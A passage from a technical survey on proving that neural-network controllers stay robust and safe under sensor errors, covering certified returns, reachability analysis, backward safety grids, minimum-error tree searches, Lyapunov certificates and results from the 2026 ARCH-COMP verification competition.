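whenever the best action $a_1$ leads the second best $a_2$ by less than a margin $\eta$ on a noisy reading. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adding this term to ordinary value learning made the network overestimate the values. In Q-learning, the target for each value depends on the highest value in the next state, so an inflated gap at one step can raise the targets for earlier steps. Wang and colleagues therefore train two networks. A reference network learns the values in the usual way, from noisy readings. The second network learns to choose the same actions but with larger gaps, and it controls the agent.

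CAMP needs a finite set of actions because the gap is between the best action and the second best. The final certificate still comes from policy smoothing with a budget for the whole episode, so it remains valid even if the gap predicts trajectory robustness poorly. Wang and colleagues report a certified average return up to twice that of the baselines.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues approached training through risk. They replace the average return with the *exponential utility*

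$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $R$ is the return. For small $\beta$ this is roughly the average plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so it penalises unpredictable returns. An agent that earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth has an average of 0.9 but a utility of about 0.87 at $\beta = -0.6$. They extend the ReCePS bound to this measure and vary $\beta$ in training separately from the $\beta$ used in the certificate.

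The experiments covered a simulated lunar lander with $\sigma = 0.05$, pole balancing with $\sigma = 0.2$, and a machine-maintenance problem with $\sigma = 0.5$. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certificates, even for the ordinary average return. On the lander, the certificates rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The maintenance problem suggests why. The machine's condition worsens from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2, or 5 once the condition reaches 9. The best policy repairs the machine once its condition passes some threshold. A risk-averse policy sets this threshold lower, so it usually still repairs in time when the reading makes the machine look healthier than it is. If the threshold is too low, the cost of needless repairs outweighs this benefit.

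The largest differences between policies appeared at large budgets, where the guarantees give little information about typical performance. On the lander, the budgets went up to 1, which is 20 times the noise. At that ratio, the policy smoothing formula guarantees almost nothing, even for an agent that succeeds in 99% of episodes. A bound of the ReCePS type then approaches the lowest return the noisy agent can get. Risk-averse training may raise the certificates at these budgets mainly by improving the agent's worst episodes.

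Li and colleagues state their result for every l$_p$ norm with finite $p$, but assume that the attacker perturbs only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues' merging argument justifies this for l2 budgets, and l1 budgets follow from l2. For $p$ above 2 the assumption is unsafe, because the attacker can reach a larger l2 length by spreading the errors out. Suppose each reading is one number with an error of 0.01, for 1,000 steps. The sequence of errors has an l4 size of 0.056 and an l2 length of 0.316. If the attacker used the same l4 budget on the first reading alone, the l2 length would be 0.056. The experiments avoid the problem by using only l1 and l2 budgets.

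### Per-step and whole-episode budgets

A per-step budget suits a faulty sensor. A joint sensor that reads 0.01 too high does so at every step, so its accumulated error eventually exceeds any fixed total. A whole-episode budget suits an attacker who must limit the total tampering, perhaps to avoid detection, and saves it for the most important steps.

A certificate for a whole-episode error budget can also be used with a per-step budget. If every error has an l2 length of at most $\epsilon$, the total l2 length over $T$ steps is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, so a certificate for that total applies. But the guarantee is lower because the certificate also covers an attacker who puts the entire amount into one reading, which the per-step limit forbids.

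This guarantee requires very large amounts of noise when the observations are images. For a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the usual Atari budget of 1/255 per pixel allows a change with an l2 length of up to 0.33, slightly more than the total for all 1,000 steps in the worked example. Over a 100-step round of Pong, the total is 3.3. An agent that wins 99% of rounds without an attack would need noise of about 1.4 per pixel to guarantee even a 50% chance of winning, which is more than the difference between black and white. Action certificates based on bounds propagated through the network can handle the per-pixel budget directly, provided they cover every step.

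### What smoothing costs

Smoothing can also lower the return when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to using smoothing, along with certified returns that fall quickly toward zero as the budget grows. The loss depends on how the policy was trained. In Wu and colleagues' Freeway tests, the return of ordinary agents fell rapidly at noise levels above $\sigma = 0.1$, while agents trained with SA-DQN or RADIAL-RL tolerated far more noise.

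The certificates also require a lot of data. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 episodes take about half an hour for pole balancing, nearly four hours for Freeway and up to 13 hours for full games of Pong. A real robot can't run faster than real time, so 10,000 episodes of 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, not counting resets. Any change to the policy requires a new set of episodes.

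For a stable system, smoothing noise can do more harm than the errors it protects against. In the earlier one-dimensional system with $k = 0.5$, reading errors of at most 0.01 can never push the state more than 0.017 from its target, however long the system runs. Smoothing noise of 0.2 typically moves the state 0.14 from its target even without an attacker, about eight times that limit. The 0.017 limit comes from knowing how the system responds to each action. Safety proofs with a model of the dynamics can use this knowledge, but policy smoothing does not.

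## What can be proved about the path a controlled system will take?

A guaranteed return does not rule out a crash. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, use a simulated highway where a car earns up to 0.6 points per step for driving fast in the right-hand lane and loses 1 point for hitting another vehicle or coming too close. Over 15 steps, a perfect drive earns 9 points. A car that drives perfectly for 14 steps and then crashes earns 7.4, while a slow car that stays safely in another lane earns nothing. A certificate for a return of 7 would permit a crash. Even if the penalty were 100 points, a guaranteed average return of 8 would still allow a crash in about 1% of drives.

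Wu and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement that the true state never enter a given set of unsafe states. They expect attacks to be rare, and during one they care more about avoiding a crash than about driving efficiently. To prove safety in this sense, an engineer has to track the state itself, which requires some knowledge of how the system responds to each action.

### Enclosing every possible state

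The *reachable set* contains all the states a system could be in at a given time. *Reachability analysis* encloses this set in a simple shape and moves the shape forward in time:

1. Draw a box around all possible starting states.
2. Enlarge it by the largest sensing error to cover every possible reading.
3. Bound the actions that the network can output for those readings, for example with convex relaxation.
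4. Apply the physics to every combination of an enclosed state and a possible action, and draw a new box around the results.
5. Repeat until the end of the period.

If no box contains an unsafe state, no sequence of errors within the limit can cause a crash, even if an attacker adapts each error to what has happened so far. But the boxes may also contain states the system can't reach, so the system may still be safe even if a box contains an unsafe state.

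The boxes can grow even when the real system is stable. If the earlier system $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -0.5(x_t + \delta_t)$ starts within 0.01 of its target of zero, and each reading is off by at most 0.01, the first reading lies within 0.02 of zero and the first action within 0.01. Combining the worst state with the worst action puts the next state within $1.2 \times 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.022$ of the target. The true limit is 0.012, because the policy acts to reduce the deviation. Before adding the effect of sensing error, a program that treats state and action as unrelated multiplies the box by 1.7 per step, whereas the real loop multiplies deviations by 0.7. After ten steps the box reaches 3.4, while the state stays within 0.0165 of its target.

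A better program keeps the action as a formula, $-0.5x$ plus or minus 0.005. Substituting this into the physics gives $0.7x$ plus or minus 0.005, and the enclosure never exceeds 0.017. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called CROWN-Reach that combines linear bounds on the network with a polynomial description of the physics in this way.

An enclosure can also grow because of its shape. Suppose the loop only rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, so no deviation ever gets larger. The first step turns a square box onto its corner, and the smallest upright box that contains it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box, including corners that no real state can reach. After ten steps, the box is 32 times its original width. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. They reduce it by using shapes with slanted or curved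 sides, or by splitting the starting box into smaller pieces.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) measured this growth for a simulated rover near an obstacle, with the rover's position readings off by up to half a metre in each direction. The paper compared the set of starting states that its own method could not prove safe with the set for NNV, a tool run with a new box at every step. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large for half a second of driving and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

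### Working backward from a crash

Lin and colleagues avoid the boxes by starting from the unsafe states and working backward on a grid. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest unsafe state, with negative values inside the unsafe set. Let $V(x,t)$ be the closest approach that the worst errors can cause from time $t$ until the end. In steps of length $\Delta t$, it satisfies

$$V(x,t) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \min_{e} V\big(f(x, \pi(x+e)),\, t+\Delta t\big) \Big\},$$

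where $e$ ranges over the permitted errors. This resembles the Bellman equation for the worst adversary in an SA-MDP, but it tracks the closest approach instead of the total reward. The system is safe from every state where $V$ is positive at the start. Lin and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, a partial differential equation.

Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator instead of analysing the images themselves. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of those test errors.

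The remaining 0.32% matters over a whole run. At ten images per second, 20 seconds of taxiing uses 200 images. If each had an independent 0.32% chance of an error outside the bounds, nearly half of all runs would contain at least one. One such error might be harmless, but the proof would no longer apply to that run.

The calculation also shows how to improve the controller. With slightly wider error bounds, which covered 99.7% of the test errors, the original controller was no longer safe, but some with different gains were. A controller that reacted too strongly to the estimated offset overcorrected and left the runway. Another gave too much weight to the estimated heading, so it drifted off course while the estimates showed it as aligned.

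In a second test, a rover drove in the dark with a position error that grew by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Simulations of 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found. As with the simulated walkers, random errors rarely produced the harmful sequence.

The main limit is the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables needs a million points at each moment, and Walker2d, which has 17, would need $10^{34}$.

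*Barrier functions* don't need the grid. A barrier function is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the controller must never let it fall too quickly. If the state is uncertain, the controller has to meet this condition for every state consistent with its sensor reading. Lin and colleagues note that a suitable barrier function may not exist if the possible error is large. For example, a car in a narrow lane may have no action that is safe for every position it could be in.

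### The smallest error that causes a collision

A tree search can find the largest sensor error that a controller tolerates before a crash becomes possible. It works for networks that choose from a finite list of actions:

1. For each action, find the smallest reading error that makes the network choose it. A network verifier checks whether an error of a given size is enough, and repeated halving narrows the size down.
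2. Score each path by the largest error it has needed so far.
3. Extend the path with the lowest score by simulating its next state.
4. Stop when a path reaches an unsafe state.

By the time the search finds a crash, it has followed every path that needs a smaller error, so no smaller error can cause a crash from that starting state within the permitted number of steps. The search also returns the sequence of false readings that causes the crash.

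Researchers used this search on a neural network version of ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. They ran it backward from many collision states until it reached a safe starting state. The smallest error they found that could lead to a collision was 0.63% of each reading's range. They didn't try every collision state, so this isn't a proven minimum for all encounters. If only the bearing of the other aircraft was wrong, the error had to reach about five degrees. Every collision required errors at more than one step, and most required them at more than 75% of the steps.

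The search also shows how close ordinary attacks come to the true worst case. On a small, 15-step pole-balancing task, the smallest error that could make the controller fail was 1.6% of the range. SA-RL, which learns an attack strategy for the whole episode, came close to this minimum, first succeeding at 1.65% and succeeding every time at 2.5%. The simpler attack, which perturbs only when the policy strongly prefers one action, needed at least 14.7%, so testing with it alone would overestimate the tolerable error ninefold.

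The guarantee applies only to finite action sets. In a formation-flying task, the researchers replayed the harmful readings on a version of the controller with continuous actions. The aircraft came close to each other but did not collide.

### Safety certificates for image inputs

Wu and colleagues use a similar tree for policies that act on images. They split the policy into one network that predicts the positions of nearby vehicles from the image and another that chooses an action from those positions. The first network can train on the true positions because the simulator provides them.

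For a given pixel budget, the TASC algorithm bounds the predicted positions and then finds every action the second network could output for positions within those bounds. It simulates each action and repeats the process from the new state, building a tree of states. If the tree contains no unsafe state, TASC raises the budget and adds only the newly possible actions. CROP-LORE builds the same kind of tree but searches for the lowest total reward, whereas TASC can stop at the first unsafe state.

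The method needs no equations for the dynamics, but it needs a deterministic simulator that can start from any state and produce the matching image. Wu and colleagues tested it in three driving scenarios over 5, 10 and 15 steps. For 10 steps, TASC had to examine less than 0.01% of all possible action sequences. This fraction would be larger for a fragile policy, which would allow more actions at each step.

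Neither ordinary training nor basic adversarial training produced useful safety certificates. The most consistent results came from combining RADIAL-RL's penalty with a second penalty that keeps the predicted positions accurate under attack.

### Proofs about a learned model

In many reinforcement learning tasks, the designer has no equations for the physics. *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, which learns a model of the dynamics during training and uses it to track sets of states. The paper calls this *abstract interpretation*, a term from software verification for running a program on sets of values instead of single values.

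Their example has a state that starts at 1. The policy's action equals its reading, which may be off by 0.5. Each step adds the action to the state, and the reward is the state plus the action. Leaving out random noise that averages zero, the calculation for two steps is:

| Quantity | Without errors | With errors up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| First reward, also the next state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
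| Second action | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Total reward | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The lower bound of 4 is exact here, since two low readings produce it. The policy pushes the state further in the direction it is already going, so treating state and action as unrelated does not loosen the bound. For a policy that corrects deviations, the same kind of calculation gives a loose bound, as in the earlier example where boxes grew by a factor of 1.7.

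CAROL compares the predicted reward without errors to this lower bound and penalises the policy when the gap is too large. The resulting certificate covers the total reward, though the same sets could in principle be used to check for unsafe states.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the learned model. CAROL's theorem assumes that the model's error at each step stays below a known limit with high probability, and it subtracts a penalty that grows with the chance of exceeding this limit and with the length of the task. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues set the model error to zero, so the reported certificates apply to the learned model and not to the simulator. Schoellig and colleagues list learned models that come with error estimates, but warn that some of these estimates are overconfident if the assumed form of the dynamics is wrong.

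The certificates also cover only short periods. Yang and colleagues trained policies with budgets of 0.05 to 0.075 but certified them at 1/255, or about 0.004. Even so, the certified reward was poor by step 10 on Ant and step 20 on HalfCheetah, where episodes last 1,000 steps. Under the MAD attack, CAROL's Ant policy had a return of 5,362, compared with 406 for the same algorithm without the penalty. That is a large gain in measured robustness, but it was measured against an attack that does not plan ahead.

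### Certificates with no time limit

A proof that uses a Lyapunov function needs to check only one step from each state, so it avoids accumulating error over time. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for controllers that act on an estimate of the state. The estimate comes from a neural network observer, which predicts the next state and corrects its prediction when the actual reading differs from the expected one.

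The proof has to follow both the true state $x$ and the estimation error, because each affects the other. Writing $\xi$ for the two together, the condition is

$$V(\xi_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(\xi_t) \quad \text{wherever } V(\xi_t) < \rho ,$$

for a fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A verifier must also confirm that the next state stays inside the region it has checked. Every trajectory that starts where $V$ is below $\rho$ then remains there and converges to the target.

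Yang and colleagues train the controller, the observer and the Lyapunov function together. They use a quick gradient search to find states that violate the condition, then train to correct the violations. After training, a slower verifier divides the region into small pieces and proves the condition on each. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box the verifier searches, including places from which the system may never recover. The new method requires this only where $V$ is below $\rho$, which makes it possible to verify larger regions.

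Verification took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose controller reads only its angle and 8.9 hours for a simulated quadrotor that senses the ground with six lidar rays. The quadrotor problem has eight dimensions, including the estimation errors.

These proofs assume exact readings and known physics, and treat only the starting state as uncertain. They can still tolerate some sensor error. If a reading error can raise $V$ by at most $c$ per step, then $V$ eventually settles below about $c/\kappa$. The guarantee still holds if this is less than $\rho$ and no error pushes the state out of the verified region. But this requires a proven value for $c$, which the published certificates don't include.

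*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies observers subject to unknown disturbances. For these observers, the stability condition becomes a matrix inequality that is extremely hard to solve for large networks.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

Another approach restricts the controller's structure so that any setting of its weights keeps the system stable. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary controller that stabilizes the system and an observer that predicts each reading. A learned network receives the "surprise", the difference between the actual reading and the prediction, and adds a correction to the controller's action.

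In a linear system with a correct model, this correction cannot create a new feedback loop. The observer receives the controller's action and includes its effect in the next prediction, so the action doesn't change the prediction error. The learned network therefore only has to be stable itself. Barbara and colleagues use a *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), whose mathematical form guarantees this, and call the combination Youla-REN. Training can then adjust the weights without any stability check.

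The argument partly fails when the system is nonlinear, the controller cannot observe the whole state and unknown disturbances act on it. Barbara and colleagues give the example

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,|x_t| + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = \min(2.5 - 5\tilde y_t,\, 0),$$

where $w_t$ is an unknown disturbance and $\tilde y_t$ is the surprise. The observer uses the same equation without $w_t$. If there is no disturbance, all trajectories converge. With a constant disturbance of 2, a system that starts at $x = 0$ with an estimate of −1 settles near −1.4. If it starts at −1 with an estimate of 0, it keeps cycling through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. Because of the absolute value, the surprise now depends on the controller's own actions.

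A weaker guarantee still holds, which is that the state stays within fixed bounds. At each step the observer cuts its error by at least half before the disturbance adds 2, so a surprise that starts below 4 always stays below 4. The learned correction then lies between −17.5 and 0, and from either starting point the state stays between −15.5 and 9.75. More generally, Barbara and colleagues prove that trajectories remain in a tube around the undisturbed path, with a width proportional to the largest disturbance. Their disturbances include measurement noise, so the result covers false readings.

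Such a tube limits how far the system can stray, but it may be wide enough to include an obstacle. An engineer would still have to compute its width and compare it with the available space.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition called ARCH-COMP tests reachability tools on systems controlled by neural networks. Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools took part in 2026 and that there were 12 benchmark problems. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. They received the true state, so the benchmarks include uncertainty about the starting state but not sensing errors.

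Problems with few variables were sometimes harder to verify than problems with many. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches and holds its target height over a five-second period. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes for the same proof and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. But no tool could verify a spacecraft docking problem over 40 seconds, even though it has only four state variables. Simulated trajectories looked safe, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grew too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance.

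Balancing a pole on a cart was also difficult, probably because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds. Covering ten seconds therefore takes 500 rounds of enclosing the possible states and actions. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each of the four variables was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

Training can make these proofs much easier. One benchmark has two controllers for the same navigation task, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the set-trained controller. A network that reacts less sharply to small changes in its input has tighter action bounds, so the enclosure grows more slowly.

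The solved problems were essentially the same as in 2025, although some proofs ran faster. JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Size, time, models and cameras

The table lists the largest or longest demonstrations of each approach.

| Method | System size | Period covered | Knowledge of the dynamics | Sensing and cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability tools (ARCH-COMP) | 12 variables for 5 s, 4 for 20 s | fixed | equations | exact state, no cameras |
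| Backward grid | 3 variables | 5 to 20 s | equations | camera replaced by an error bound |
| Minimum-error tree search | 8 variables (simulated lunar lander) | 30 steps | deterministic simulator | errors in numerical readings |
| TASC | image input | 15 steps | deterministic simulator with images | small changes to every pixel |
| CAROL | simulated Ant | fewer than 10 steps | learned model | errors in numerical readings |
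| Lyapunov function | 8 variables, including estimation errors | unlimited | equations | exact lidar, no cameras |
| Youla-REN | no verification step to limit it | unlimited | stabilizing controller and accurate observer | bounded measurement noise, no cameras |

The two methods that handle cameras leave different gaps. The backward grid covers any cause of error, including glare, dirt on the lens or a printed patch, but only if the resulting position error stays within the bound. Engineers have to set that bound from test images, which may not include the conditions the machine later operates in. TASC needs no such bound because it analyses the network that processes the image, but its proof starts from simulated images and allows only tiny changes to each pixel. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover a printed patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.
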